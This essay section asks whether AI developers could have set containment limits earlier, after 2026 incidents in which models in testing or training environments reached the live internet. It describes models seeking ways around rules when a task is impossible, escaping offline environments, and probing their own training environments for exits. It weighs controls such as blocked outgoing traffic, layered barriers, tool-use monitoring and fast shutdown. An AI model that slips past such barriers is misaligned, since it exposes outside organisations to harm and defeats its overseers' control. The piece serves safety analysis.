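Some of the new practices concern the task itself. Testers should confirm that a task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible one may look for a way around the rules. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access. If it does have access, it may misread evidence that the systems it finds are real.

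### Could the companies have set these limits earlier?

There is a good case that developers could have set the most important limits in advance. Eighteen months before the first disclosures, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) warned that models could cause harm during training and internal use, when pre-release tests would not help. It compared this with research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security begins long before there is a product.

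OpenAI had also accepted the principle. In April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level. After the July incident, Fortune examined whether an OpenAI model had reached the level at which the company had promised to halt development (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical capabilities.

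Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April 2026, which included blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It did not secure outside organisations' test environments in the same way. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by third parties.

Testers could have banned internet access without predicting how a model would get out. A test that is meant to be offline doesn't need a connection, so the tester can remove it. The same reasoning supports adding a second barrier, since any single setting can be wrong.

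The case against judging in hindsight is that these warnings stand out only because they came true. METR's warning also covered sabotaged research, stolen model weights and models that recruit human supporters. A company with limited staff had to decide which of these to prepare for first. Axios reports that most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical. The price of monitoring every run would also have been harder to justify before any serious incident.

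September's incident is the best evidence for this side. OpenAI had written down the right limit by then, and in its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough, it assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. That assumption was false, which shows that a developer can derive the right limit without knowing whether the software enforces it.

| Limit | Could the companies have derived it? | What they learned from the incidents |
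|---|---|---|
| No live internet access by default | Yes | The barriers had gaps |
| Several independent barriers | Yes | One wrong setting was enough to expose outsiders |
| Monitoring of all tool use | Yes, at a high cost | Their earlier monitoring left out risky runs |
| Automatic pause and a fast stop | The need for them, but not the exact time | People can take hours to stop a run |
| Rules stated as instructions to the model | Probably not | A false claim about the environment may mislead the model |

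The companies could still have found many of the gaps without an accident by attacking their own barriers. Anthropic had been using models to probe its own training and testing environments since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, but the July incidents happened in an outside organisation's environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company's strongest models looked for ways out and found some. Morone and Woodhouse recommended this kind of deliberate testing, but OpenAI did it on this scale only after outsiders had suffered some of the harm from earlier failures.

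OpenAI now says, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

A developer that waits for this evidence may lose ground to one that doesn't. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has therefore proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would cover how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI hasn't said where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.
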